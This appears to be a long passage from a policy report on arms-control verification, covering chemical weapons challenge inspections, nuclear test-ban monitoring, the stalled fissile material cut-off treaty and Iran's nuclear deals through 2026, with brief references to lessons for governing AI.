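1. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land.
2. It must bring them to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival in the country. If it disputes where that edge should be, the argument can last up to another 72 hours.
3. Inspectors must be inside within 108 hours of their arrival. They then have 84 hours, unless the host agrees to more.

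A host could remove a lot of evidence in 108 hours. The annex therefore requires it to start recording vehicles leaving the site no later than 12 hours after the inspection team arrives in the country, and the inspectors can watch the exits once they reach the site. Under managed access, the host can shroud equipment, log off computers, or limit inspectors to a sample of buildings that they choose at random. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question another way.

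### What the commission settled by 1997

The convention was to enter into force 180 days after the 65th ratification, but no earlier than January 1995. The preparatory commission first met in The Hague in February 1993, and its members expected to finish in about two years. Ratifications were slow, and the 65th, from Hungary, came only in October 1996. The commission left much of the recruitment and training of inspectors until then because nobody wanted to pay inspectors before the treaty was due to take effect.

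By the time the convention took effect on 29 April 1997, the commission had prepared declaration forms, an equipment list, a training programme and draft rules for protecting confidential information. Inspections began that June. The new Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) completed its 1,000th inspection in 2001, and by mid-2014 it had carried out more than 5,500 in over 80 countries.

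The commission could not settle some questions and passed them on to the members as a list of unresolved issues. One was how low the concentration of a listed chemical had to be for a mixture to qualify for the convention's low-concentration exemption. Until governments agreed on the last of the common limits in 2009, they used their own figures, so a company might have to declare a mixture in one country but not in another. Another unresolved issue was how to decide whether a rusting shell from before 1946 was still usable as a weapon.

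These gaps caused years of argument but did not stop inspectors from working, because the treaty already gave them the right to enter and set how often they could. The commission in The Hague mostly filled in details, whereas the IAEA committee of 1970 had to write the basic terms of access.

Writing the terms into the treaty did not fully protect them either. In 1998 Congress passed a law that lets the US president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country, though the convention has no such exemption.

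### The challenge inspection nobody has requested

No government is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect. The voting rules are not the obstacle, because an inspection goes ahead unless at least 31 of the 41 members of the OPCW's council, a three-quarters majority, vote against it within 12 hours.

States have had occasions to request a challenge inspection. In the convention's early years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it but never asked for an inspection. The journal article *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested one in April 2018, after a chemical attack in the town of Douma. They launched air strikes instead. The OPCW investigated chemical attacks in Syria through fact-finding missions that its director-general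 set up in 2014, but these were not challenge inspections.

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) argues that states do not request challenge inspections when the suspected violator is backed by a great power. This fits Syria, which Russia protected, better than it fits Iran. A simpler explanation is that a request is risky for the accuser. The accuser may have to reveal how it learned about the site, and if inspectors find nothing, the suspect can claim to have been cleared. The accuser may also face a request in return, which would be awkward for a country whose law allows the president to turn inspectors away.

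The threat of a challenge inspection may have deterred some violations, but this is hard to check because deterred violations leave no trace. The OPCW has rehearsed the procedure, including in a trial inspection in the United States in 2001, but it is still unknown whether a government that was hiding something would let the inspectors in.

### Twenty years of preparation for a test ban

Work on verifying a comprehensive nuclear test ban started long before governments agreed to negotiate one. After an expert meeting in Geneva in July 1973, two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded that occasional meetings would never produce a monitoring system, and they wanted a permanent group with an official mandate. Sweden formally proposed the group in the spring of 1976, and the negotiating body in Geneva, the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament (1976), set it up on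 22 July.

The Group of Scientific Experts included seismologists from both sides of the Cold War. It had to describe a worldwide network of seismic stations, the communications between them and the centres that would process their data. Governments would make the political decision about whether such a network was good enough, so the group could keep meeting after American, British and Soviet talks on a full test ban broke off in 1980.

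At first the technology was slow. Console (2025), in *The GSE Story*, recalls that analysts at each station measured the signals by eye and sent the results by telex over the world's weather network. He was one of the group's Italian members. The group then ran three large tests, mostly on natural earthquakes:

| Test | What the participants did |
|---|---|
| 1984 | Exchanged short summaries of each signal, such as its arrival time and strength |
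| 1991 | Added full recordings, and analysed the data at centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia |
| 1995–2000 | Ran a single prototype data centre in Arlington, with more than 50 countries taking part |

The group replaced the four centres with one after trying both arrangements. The main advantage of its long programme over the 1958 Conference of Experts was that the group could drop a design that did not work without either side accusing the other of going back on a deal.

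### The terms agreed in 1994–96

In December 1993 the UN General Assembly unanimously supported negotiations on a comprehensive test ban, according to the Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1996). Talks began in Geneva the next month. The mandate, reprinted there, called for an "effectively verifiable" treaty and at least two working groups, one on verification. It also required negotiators to take the experts' work into account. Governments thus negotiated the ban and its verification together, after most of the research on seismic methods had been done.

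The third test ran during most of the talks. In January 1996 a scientist from NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute, presented lessons from the test at a conference, later published in NORSAR's *Monitoring a CTBT* (1996). The test had been planned around 58 primary and 93 auxiliary seismic stations. The treaty settled on 50 and 120, and a protocol lists their locations. The treaty also adds networks that detect sound waves in the oceans and the air and sample the atmosphere for radioactive particles and gases. These were modelled on the seismic network but lacked its twenty years of trials.

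On-site inspection was harder to agree on, and the experts' work did little to help. As in 1958, the dispute was over who decides whether a suspicious event leads to an inspection. The United States wanted inspections to go ahead unless a council voted to stop them, and China wanted each one to need the council's approval. The final text requires 30 of the council's 51 members to approve an inspection, and no country has a veto.

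| | Challenge inspection for chemical weapons | On-site inspection for nuclear tests |
|---|---|---|
| Council vote | Goes ahead unless 31 of 41 members vote to stop it | Needs 30 of 51 members in favour |
| Area | A site that the requesting state names | Up to 1,000 square kilometres |
| Maximum length | 84 hours, unless the host agrees to more | 130 days |
| Use so far | None known | Impossible until entry into force |

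Under the test ban, 22 council members could block an inspection just by abstaining. But up to 40 inspectors could search an area twice as large as the United States requested in 1963 and drill for radioactive samples.

The negotiators also had to decide when the test ban would enter into force. Any 65 ratifications were enough for the chemical convention, but several governments did not want to be bound by a test ban unless all the countries with nuclear weapons, or the means to make them, were bound too. The text therefore required ratification by 44 named countries with nuclear technology. India, one of the 44, said it would not sign, and in August 1996 it blocked consensus in Geneva. Supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September.

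### Monitoring without a treaty in force

The treaty requires its verification system to be operational on the day the treaty enters into force. Someone therefore had to build the system beforehand and run its stations long enough to know whether they worked. The signatories set up a preparatory commission for this work in November 1996, and its staff started in Vienna the following March. The commission is generally known as the CTBTO, the initials of the permanent organisation it is supposed to become.

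The International Monitoring System is to have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. According to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), 293 stations were certified as meeting all the technical requirements at the end of 2025. Another eight were installed but not yet certified, and 14 of the laboratories were certified to analyse radioactive particles. Data go to a centre in Vienna, which took over its software from the prototype in Arlington. Within hours of a suspected explosion, all signatories receive an estimate of its place, time and size.

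The system detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests. The first, in 2006, was small, and the network was only 60% complete, but 20 stations picked it up, according to a comment by the commission's then head in Rebecca Johnson's *Unfinished Business* (2009).

The monitoring could start early mainly because it intrudes very little. A station in Norway can record an explosion in Asia with only Norway's permission. The stations also benefit governments whether or not the treaty is in force, for example through faster tsunami warnings. An on-site inspection, by contrast, means foreigners searching and perhaps drilling in a country that other governments suspect of cheating, and without a binding treaty that country can refuse.

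The commission can only rehearse this part. Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) describes a six-week exercise that began in October, with about 250 experts and 150 tonnes of equipment. The commission's head, Robert Floyd, explained to Chernenko in *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»* that some participants played the inspectors and others the country under suspicion. Russian experts took part in the exercise, which was the third on this scale, after Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014.

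The lack of a right to inspect matters most for very small explosions, which the stations may not detect or identify. In late 2025 President Trump accused Russia and China of secret tests, and both denied it. If the treaty were in force and all three countries had joined, the United States could have asked for an inspection.

### Why readiness did not bring ratification

By July 2026, 188 countries had signed the treaty and 179 had ratified it, according to a CTBTO fact sheet (2026). Under the chemical convention's rule, it would have been in force for well over fifteen years. It is not in force because nine of the 44 required ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023.

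Concerns about verification were central to the US Senate's rejection of the test ban treaty in October 1999, according to Woo and Hoell in *Leveraging the CTBT's verification provisions for promoting entry-into-force*. The monitoring system had hardly been built then, so senators had to judge it as a plan. It now has a record they could examine, but the Senate has not voted on the treaty again. The first Trump administration said it would not seek ratification.

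The other holdouts' reasons have even less to do with detection, and better seismometers would not have changed their positions. Russia said it revoked its ratification to put itself on the same footing as the United States, according to Kommersant's *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*. A few weeks later, in December 2023, Russia completed the last of its 32 monitoring facilities, and it still sends their data to Vienna. India objected in 1996 that the treaty did not commit the nuclear powers to disarm, and North Korea wanted to test nuclear weapons.

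The monitoring system is still useful, because a signatory considering a secret test has to expect that other governments will notice all but the smallest explosions. The CTBTO credits the treaty with a strong norm against testing, noting that countries have tested on only ten occasions since 1996, compared with more than 2,000 tests in the previous five decades. The treaty probably contributed to this decline, though the Soviet Union and the United States had stopped testing by 1992, before the negotiations began.

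A provisional system also gets harder to maintain the longer it lasts. Only 50 of the 89 host countries have signed formal agreements or arrangements covering matters such as customs clearance for spare parts. Some of the equipment is near the end of its life, and the commission has been postponing its replacement. In late 2025 the signatories froze the budget for the next two years, with no increase for inflation.

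## The fissile material treaty: a dispute over whether to negotiate verification at all

After work on the test ban ended in 1996, the next item for the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating body in Geneva, was a fissile material cut-off treaty, which would ban producing plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. Every nuclear weapon needs one or the other, so a country's stock limits how many weapons it can build.

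Non-nuclear members of the NPT have already given up making fissile material for weapons, so a treaty banning its production would mainly affect eight countries: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Israel and Pakistan. Governments have argued for years about whether the treaty's negotiating mandate should require verification. This dispute is the closest historical match to the question of whether verification is part of negotiating a treaty or a later stage.

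### Verification in the mandate

The idea of a ban on producing fissile material for weapons is older than the NPT. Mian and von Hippel (2015) recount that the United States proposed a cut-off in the mid-1950s and the Soviet Union rejected it, and that the roles were reversed in the early 1980s. President Clinton revived the proposal in 1993. That December, the UN General Assembly agreed by consensus to recommend negotiating a "non-discriminatory, multilateral and internationally and effectively verifiable treaty", and asked the IAEA to help examine how to verify it (*Prohibition of the production of fissile materials for nuclear weapons*, 1993).

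The conference then asked a Canadian ambassador, Gerald Shannon, to find out on what terms its members would negotiate. *Report of Ambassador Gerald E. Shannon of Canada on Consultations* (Shannon, 1995) proposed a mandate that repeated the Assembly's wording, including "effectively verifiable". Governments disagreed mainly over whether the treaty should cover only future production or also existing stocks. Shannon left this open by recording that any delegation could raise it once talks began. Governments had thus agreed that the treaty would have verification terms before they agreed on what it would limit.

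The IAEA's staff concluded in 1995 that a system quite similar to its existing safeguards could verify a cut-off. In August 1998 the conference set up a committee to negotiate under Shannon's mandate. The talks lasted a couple of weeks, until the annual session ended. Under the conference's rules, talks do not carry over automatically to the next year, and the members could not agree to resume them.

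### The American reversal

In January 1999 an American arms control official, Michael Guhin, said that routine monitoring of all production plants and newly made material, together with challenge inspections, would be enough for an effective system. But on 29 July 2004 the American ambassador announced that a policy review had "raised serious concerns that realistic, effective verification" of the treaty was not achievable (Sanders, 2004, *U.S. Proposals to the Conference on Disarmament*). The United States still wanted a treaty but wanted the words "effectively verifiable" removed from the mandate. *Bush Shifts Fissile Material Ban Policy* (Boese, 2004) reports that an official interviewed for the article would not explain what the phrase meant or why the assessment had changed.

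Few governments agreed. When the UN General Assembly voted that autumn on a Canadian resolution supporting Shannon's mandate, only the United States and Palau voted against it, and Britain and Israel abstained.

In May 2006 the United States presented its own mandate, without the verification requirement, and a complete treaty text. Its *Draft Treaty on the Cessation of Production of Fissile Material* (2006) would have banned separating plutonium, or enriching uranium to 20% or more, for use in weapons. Countries could keep their existing stocks and go on making fuel for naval reactors. It did not provide for inspectors. Parties could use their own "national means and methods", ask one another for explanations, and take complaints and evidence to the UN Security Council, much as under the Biological Weapons Convention. The treaty would enter into force once the five nuclear-weapon states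 recognised by the NPT had ratified it, and would last fifteen years unless the parties agreed by consensus to extend it.

### The argument for a quick ban

The American case is set out in the United States' *White Paper on a Fissile Material Cutoff Treaty* (2006) and in a speech by Rademaker (2004), in *The Test of Effective Multilateralism*. It has five steps:

1. Verification is effective only if it gives high confidence that the other parties are complying.
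2. No inspection system could give that confidence, and even an attempt would put military secrets at risk and cost more than many countries would accept.
3. Negotiating inspections would take years. With five years of talks and then ratification, the treaty would enter into force after roughly a decade.
4. Until then, countries could go on enlarging their stocks, so an early ban would be more useful than a late one.
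5. Inspections that only looked effective could be worse than none, because governments might stop watching for violations themselves.

In *Five Plus Three*, published in Arms Control Today, Christopher Ford, who had worked on verification in the Bush State Department, gave technical reasons for the second step. The treaty would ban production only for weapons, so inspectors who found newly enriched uranium would have to establish whether it was for bombs or submarines. They would also have to tell new plutonium from exempt old plutonium, which is difficult if a country has reprocessed the old material. Dust samples would reveal little at a weapons plant that has been contaminated for decades.

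These are real difficulties, but the first step sets a stricter standard than the usual American test of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond. *FMCT Verification* (Ford, 2009) reports that during the START talks, Secretary of State James Baker added that verification should also reveal patterns of smaller violations. Under the test of military significance, how much material inspectors must be able to find depends on which country is cheating. Ford's example was China, which he thought had 200 to 300 weapons. Secretly making material for another 30 would not entirely upset the strategic balance, whereas material for even one or two would matter a great deal in a country that had none.

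The IAEA's figure is 8 kilograms of plutonium per weapon, so a country would need 240 kilograms for 30 weapons. Between the United States and Russia, a violation might have to involve hundreds of weapons to matter, according to Arms Control Today's *Can a Fissile Material Cutoff Treaty Be Effectively Verified?* Two hundred weapons would take 1.6 tonnes, and a plant that could produce that much would be harder to hide. Ford himself thought that a treaty limited to the eight countries might have "a fighting chance" of effective verification. The American conclusion was therefore more convincing for a worldwide treaty than for one limited to the countries the ban was chiefly meant to restrain.

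The fourth step has a different weakness, which is that a quick treaty might have bound only the countries that had already stopped producing material for weapons. By 2004 the United States, Russia, Britain and France had announced that they had stopped, and China had reportedly stopped too. India and Pakistan were the countries believed to be still producing it, and Israel's activities were unclear, but the American draft could enter into force without any of these three. India was also asking for verification.

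### The argument for keeping verification in

Peru's representative told the conference in May 2006 that any fissile material treaty must have a verification mechanism. India's ambassador explained that each party had to be sure the others were keeping their promises, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Fissile Material Production Proposal Flawed*.

Satellites and spies would not give all parties that assurance equally, because the United States could see far more than most of the countries it was asking to sign. An enrichment plant can also be hard to recognise from outside. A ban without inspections might therefore make governments feel safer than they were, which the Americans had also said about weak inspections.

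Supporters of verification also denied that it was hopeless. The Arms Control Association replied that no system is "100 percent effective, nor is it free", and that American allies still considered this one feasible. The Arms Control Today article on effective verification suggested that inspectors concentrate on finding secret enrichment and reprocessing plants, so they would depend less on dating individual samples. For naval fuel, it pointed to instruments that the United States, Russia and the IAEA had worked on together. These could confirm, for instance, that a closed container held at least an agreed mass of plutonium without revealing the plutonium's shape or exact composition. This was evidence only about methods, because the United States and Russia had not put the system into practice. They still disagreed about costs, which materials to include and when monitoring should end.

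In *The Fissban*, du Preez (2005) reports that critics opposed leaving existing stocks until after signature because this would let the nuclear powers buy time, with no guarantee that they would ever act. He notes that some would argue for postponing verification too, and the same objection applies. Once the United States had its ban, it would have had little reason to negotiate inspections later, since it considered them futile. There is a precedent in the Biological Weapons Convention, which still has no inspectors.

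### Agreeing the ban first

Some governments were willing to negotiate verification separately from the treaty. According to UN Geneva's *Conference Continues Discussion on Stockpiles of Fissile Material* (2006), Australia's ambassador, Caroline Millar, said in 2006 that the treaty should include verification but that agreeing to end production was the priority. She said a verification system "agreed in secondary agreements could be the way forward". Belgium considered verification very important but was prepared to discuss it later.

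The Arms Control Today article had proposed this arrangement in more detail, using the NPT as its model. Governments would make the political commitment in one treaty and negotiate inspection rules separately. They could then establish the ban sooner and update the rules more easily than if the rules were written into the treaty, as they are in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

But the NPT required its non-nuclear members to conclude safeguards agreements by a deadline. The American draft contained no such requirement. If Australia's idea was to work like the NPT, the treaty would have needed at least a commitment to accept inspections and a deadline for agreeing on them.

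It is unclear whether the Bush administration would have accepted this. Ford maintained that American officials were willing to discuss verification and perhaps adopt some measures. He said they objected only to a mandate that required them to achieve effective verification before anyone knew whether it was possible. The Dutch ambassador pointed out that members could still raise verification under the American mandate. However, the American white paper discouraged the attempt, describing efforts to negotiate effective verification as "time-consuming and, we believe, futile".

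The attempt to save time also risked immediate delay, because any change to the mandate needed the agreement of all 65 members of the conference. The Arms Control Association predicted that reopening the mandate would delay the talks further, and by 2005 the new American position was helping to stall them, according to Arms Control Today's *Treaty Dispute Prolongs Conference on Disarmament Deadlock*.

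### Why the talks did not start

The dispute over verification cannot be the only cause of the deadlock, because the talks had already been stuck for six years when the dispute began. Between 1998 and 2004 the United States supported an effectively verifiable treaty. China and Russia wanted parallel negotiations on weapons in outer space, and many non-aligned countries wanted more attention to nuclear disarmament. China and Russia softened their demand in 2003, as Tyson (2004) reported, but a year later they still opposed a conference that worked only on the cut-off, while the United States wanted a cut-off mandate not linked to other subjects.

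The deadlock also outlasted the dispute over verification. Meerburg and von Hippel report in *Complete Cutoff* that President Obama promised to seek a "verifiable treaty". In 2009 his administration accepted a mandate that again required effective verification. Ford complained that the administration had not explained why the earlier conclusion was wrong. In May 2009 the conference adopted a programme of work that included the negotiations, but Pakistan kept them from starting, both then and in later years.

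Pakistan's main objection concerned existing stocks. Since Shannon's consultations, it had wanted the treaty to cover them, as had Egypt, Iran and Algeria. If, for example, India had enough material for 150 weapons and Pakistan enough for 100, a ban on future production would make that difference permanent, and even perfect inspections would not reduce it. Some analysts suspected that Pakistan wanted a delay so that it could produce more material first. In either case, a better verification system would not have persuaded it to begin negotiations.

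India and the five recognised nuclear-weapon states wanted to limit the treaty to future production. The nuclear-weapon states argued, among other things, that nobody could account reliably for everything they had made. Du Preez gives an estimate of between 1,200 and 2,000 tons for world stocks, and some of the production records went back half a century. The IAEA had found it difficult to reconstruct past production even in South Africa, which had made relatively little highly enriched uranium.

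The argument over stocks was also partly about verification. South Africa's delegate said in 2006 that exempting stocks would create an area where nobody could verify the cut-off. If countries had to declare all their material, inspectors could treat any undeclared plutonium as a violation without working out when it was made. But they would then need access to the nuclear powers' weapons programmes. Ford concluded that, if the same rules had to apply to everyone, the treaty could be relatively verifiable or negotiable, "but probably not both".

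### Expert groups and the position in 2026

With the conference blocked, governments moved some of the discussion elsewhere. In 2012 the UN General Assembly asked for a group of governmental experts, which reached consensus on a report in 2015. A second group met in 2017 and 2018 to recommend elements of a future treaty. Both groups could study definitions, scope and verification, but not negotiate. In late 2023 the General Assembly welcomed their work and again called for a treaty based on Shannon's mandate.

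Formal negotiations have not begun as of 2026, 31 years after Shannon's report. Researchers continue to propose designs, such as Pavel Podvig's *A Simple Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty* (2025). The nearest thing to a cut-off is a set of voluntary national moratoria with no agreed verification terms. The American moratorium dates from 1988, five years before the General Assembly first called for an effectively verifiable treaty.

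## Iran's nuclear programme: an interim deal before a full one

Diplomats dealing with Iran's nuclear programme started with an interim deal, unlike the Conference on Disarmament, which has failed for three decades to negotiate a complete treaty on fissile material. On 24 November 2013, Iran and six powers (the United States, Britain, France, Russia, China and Germany) concluded the Joint Plan of Action, which froze parts of the programme while they negotiated a full agreement. Some writers propose starting with an interim deal for AI too. In June 2026 the United States and Iran signed another interim deal, this time with almost no verification terms, and it collapsed within weeks.

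### The freeze of 2013

Iran was using centrifuges to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium has about 140 other atoms for each atom of uranium-235. Iran had enriched some of its uranium to 20%, which leaves only four other atoms for each atom of uranium-235, so it had already done most of the work needed to reach the 90% typical of weapons.

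*Verification and the Iran Deal* (Hibbs 2014) describes the main commitments. Iran would stop enriching uranium to 20%, dilute or convert its existing 20% stock, stop installing centrifuges and cap its stock of enriched uranium gas. It would also make no fuel for an unfinished reactor at Arak that could have produced plutonium. The freeze was to last six months, and the parties could renew it.

In return, the powers released about $4.2 billion of Iran's frozen oil revenue in instalments and suspended sanctions on petrochemicals, gold and car manufacturing. They kept the main sanctions on oil sales and banking.

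Most of the checks could start at once, because IAEA inspectors already visited Iran's declared plants under the safeguards agreement that the NPT requires. The plan gave them daily access to the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, where they could see whether Iran had stopped enriching to 20% or was adding centrifuges. The IAEA had to negotiate new arrangements with Iran before it could monitor the workshops that made centrifuges or read the plants' surveillance records every day. It had done similar monitoring of centrifuge production when Iran suspended enrichment under a 2003 deal with European governments, using records of special steel and aluminium to set a baseline.

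The plan took effect on 20 January 2014, eight weeks after the governments agreed on it. Hibbs had expected the extra monitoring to cost a small fraction of the agency's existing budget for Iran. It cost about €1 million a month, roughly doubling that budget, according to figures in Hibbs and Persbo (2015), *Verification in Iran*. Hibbs and Persbo also judged that Iran had kept to the plan.

### What the interim deal left vague

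The negotiators had planned four steps. In secret talks, the United States and Iran reduced these to an initial and a final step, which sped up the process but left much of what lay between them undefined. Hibbs thought the parties' quick success had left it unclear how to negotiate the final deal.

Hibbs's main example was the IAEA's investigation into whether Iran had once worked on a nuclear weapon. The plan set no deadline for resolving it and created a commission of the seven governments that would work with the agency to "facilitate resolution of past and present issues of concern". During the talks, senior IAEA officials worried that the powers, if in a hurry to finish, might press the agency to accept weak answers from Iran. Experts told Hibbs that Iran's duties under its safeguards agreement should stay separate from whatever it promised the powers.

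Other critics objected to a point the plan had settled, that Iran could go on enriching uranium under a final deal, within limits still to be negotiated. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, called the plan a historic mistake, and members of the US Congress threatened new sanctions. President Obama defended the plan by saying that Iran could no longer use negotiations as cover for advancing its programme.

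Events mostly supported Obama. Iran's enrichment programme did not advance during the talks, the main sanctions stayed in place, and the parties reached a full agreement. But the worry about the weapons investigation was reasonable. In December 2015 the IAEA reported that, before the end of 2003, Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to building a bomb, and that some of Iran's explanations did not fit the evidence. The IAEA's board closed the investigation the same month.

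### What the 2015 agreement added

The parties had aimed to conclude the final deal and start carrying it out within a year. Instead, they extended the freeze several times and took nearly twenty months to conclude the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, on 14 July 2015. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium and run about 5,000 centrifuges.

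Nearly all of the IAEA's tasks were ones it had carried out before in Iran or elsewhere, but the agreement extended them to the whole supply chain. According to Hibbs and Persbo, the IAEA was to monitor uranium ore processing for 25 years and the enrichment limits, including centrifuges in storage, for up to 20. To build a bomb in secret, a government would therefore have needed a hidden source of uranium as well as a hidden plant.

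The agreement also set a procedure for inspecting places that Iran had not declared. If Iran refused access, the parties had to resolve the dispute within 24 days. Hibbs and Persbo thought environmental samples would still reveal work with uranium after that delay. But Iran might by then have removed a few centrifuges that carried no traces of uranium, or evidence of weapons research that used no nuclear material. Some officials had demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", but American negotiators later said only a military occupation could make those possible.

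One verification term was weaker in the final deal than in the interim one. Under the interim plan, Iran was to ratify the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, within a year of the final agreement. In the 2015 deal, Iran agreed only to apply it provisionally and to start ratification in 2023, when the powers were due to lift a second round of sanctions. Iranian sources told Hibbs and Persbo that holding back ratification gave Tehran leverage over American lawmakers who might block that relief.

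### Inspection before relief

After concluding the agreement, Iran had to take a list of physical steps, and the IAEA had to confirm them, before Iran received the main sanctions relief. Over the next six months, Iran removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges, shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia and filled the core of the Arak reactor with concrete. On 16 January 2016, known as Implementation Day, the IAEA reported that Iran had completed the steps, and the United States and the European Union lifted their main nuclear sanctions the same day.

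Verification operations thus came after the parties agreed on the text but before Iran got most of what it had bargained for. This order protected the powers against a false promise from Iran, and it gave Iran a reason to let inspectors work quickly. It was possible because the agreement stated exactly what inspectors had to confirm. A vaguer condition, such as "substantial progress", would have led to a new negotiation in the autumn of 2015.

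Inspections did not protect Iran from a change of government in Washington. In May 2018 President Trump withdrew from the agreement and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had reported that Iran was keeping its main commitments. He objected mainly to the deal's terms, such as the expiry dates of its limits. Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019, stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021 and later enriched uranium to 60%.

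### After the strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations because it had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined in. In July, under a new law, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, accusing it of failing to condemn the attack. After a new framework deal in September, Iran let inspectors visit undamaged sites such as the Tehran Research Reactor, as Daily Sabah's *IAEA inspectors return to Iranian nuclear sites* (2025) reported. It did not let them visit the bombed plants.

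Before the strikes, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%. If all of it was at 60%, it contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, roughly ten times the 25 kilograms that the agency counts as enough for a weapon. The Straits Times reports in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* that the agency believes more than 200 kilograms of the stockpile remains at one site. The location of the rest, up to 240 kilograms and enough for five weapons by the same measure, is even less certain.

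The NPT obliges Iran to accept safeguards whether or not it has a deal with Washington, but in practice inspectors' access became subject to negotiation. During talks in Oman in February 2026, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, himself linked the full return of inspectors to a wider agreement, according to Kurdistan24's *IAEA Chief Signals Readiness to Resume Inspections at Iran’s Nuclear Facilities*. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again.

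### The memorandum of June 2026

After mediation by Pakistan and Qatar, the American and Iranian presidents signed a fourteen-point memorandum on 17 June. Neither government published the text at the time, but an American official read it to reporters, and *Iran live updates* (Brennan, El-Bawab and Shalvey, 2026) contains a transcript. The memorandum declared an end to the war and gave the parties 60 days, which they could extend, to negotiate a final deal.

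The memorandum's nuclear terms were brief. Iran would "maintain the current status quo of its nuclear program". The two governments would agree later on how to deal with the enriched uranium, at a minimum by diluting it in Iran under IAEA supervision. They would also set up a mechanism to monitor compliance. The memorandum did not mention when inspectors could return or where they could go.

The freeze was almost impossible to check in June 2026 because inspectors had not seen the bombed plants for a year and had no baseline for judging changes. In 2013 they had known how many centrifuges Iran had installed and could come back the next day to count them again.

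Iran's benefits also came earlier than under the 2015 deal. The United States was to start lifting its naval blockade and issue waivers for Iranian oil exports immediately after signature, and talks on the nuclear terms would begin only once such measures were under way. None of these steps depended on an inspector's report. In return, Iran promised safe passage for ships through the Strait of Hormuz, and anyone could see whether tankers were moving.

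The two governments disagreed about inspections within a week. After talks in Switzerland, Vice President Vance announced that Iran had agreed to let inspectors return. Trump wrote that Iran had accepted the highest level of inspection for all time, while Vance conceded there was no timetable yet, according to Hirado.hu's *Teherán nem engedi be a NAÜ-ellenőröket a megrongálódott nukleáris létesítményekbe* (2026). Iran's foreign ministry denied any plan for inspections at the bombed sites. Iran's ambassador in Geneva said the subject belonged to the "next phase" under the memorandum, according to SigmaLive's *Ιράν: Δεν θα επιτρέψει στην IAEA επιθεώρηση πυρηνικών εγκαταστάσεων*. The memorandum's wording was vague enough to allow his interpretation.

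Verification did not cause the collapse, though. Fighting resumed in July after a dispute over shipping in the strait, and the 60-day deadline passed on 17 August. By then the parties had set up working groups on nuclear issues and on monitoring (Arab News, *Pakistan-brokered deadline for US-Iran peace deal expires with talks stalled*), but inspectors had not entered any of the bombed plants. By contrast, if the 2014 talks had failed, the IAEA would still have had months of daily observations from Natanz and Fordow.

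### Which terms could wait

Before the memorandum, the Arms Control Association's *The Trump Administration Must Prioritize Verification in Iran Talks* set out what a quick deal to end the war should contain. Its author, Kelsey Davenport, accepted that the negotiators had neither the time nor the expertise for a full inspection regime. She wanted the first deal to settle these points:

- **Dates.** Iran would have deadlines for reporting where its enriched uranium is, and inspectors would have a date for returning to all nuclear sites.
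- **New plants.** Iran would tell the IAEA as soon as it decided to build one. Under the older rule, which Iran says it has gone back to, a state can wait until six months before nuclear material arrives.
- **Wider access.** Iran would apply the Additional Protocol, at least provisionally, so that inspectors could look for centrifuges in places that hold no uranium.
- **The inspectorate.** The IAEA would lead the checks, and any separate American monitoring would be secondary.

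Davenport would leave harder questions for later talks, such as how to verify that nobody is doing weapons research. Some could not be answered yet. For example, if inspectors cannot account for all the uranium enriched to 60%, they may need closer surveillance of the remaining centrifuges. To make sure the later talks happen, she suggested holding back some of Iran's benefits until it had agreed on detailed monitoring and implemented it.

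Davenport is less firm about dates later in the article, where she allows that a first deal might state only the broad duties and leave some timelines to consultations with the IAEA. That would resemble the NPT's treatment of safeguards, but would rely on money instead of a treaty deadline. The June memorandum mostly fell short of this standard. It gave the IAEA a role in diluting the uranium, which Davenport also favoured, but it set no dates for access and made no benefit conditional on access.

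### The position in December 2026

On 9 September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council, where Russia and China can veto any action. In November Grossi proposed a gradual return of inspectors, starting with technical talks, to build confidence for a broader agreement. Iran replied that the security situation made this impossible for now, according to Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Iran gegen Wiederaufnahme von Inspektionen*. Deputy foreign minister Kazem Gharibabadi said on 15 November that inspectors would get no access until Iran's conditions were met and the war was over for good. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reported that he suspected the request was meant to find out how well American weapons had worked. Whatever his motives, an accurate list of what survived would help anyone planning another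 strike.

Qatar has drafted another interim deal, according to a 5 December Xinhua report citing the Associated Press. The United States would lift its blockade and release some frozen assets, and Iran would admit IAEA inspectors to the bombed sites. Iran would then reopen the Strait of Hormuz under an arrangement with Oman that Washington opposes. Nuclear negotiations would begin once both sides had carried out the deal.

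| | Joint Plan of Action, 2013 | June memorandum, 2026 | Qatari draft, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim nuclear limit | Specified steps, including no enrichment to 20% | "Status quo" | None reported |
| Inspectors' access | Daily, at enrichment plants | No terms | Bombed sites |
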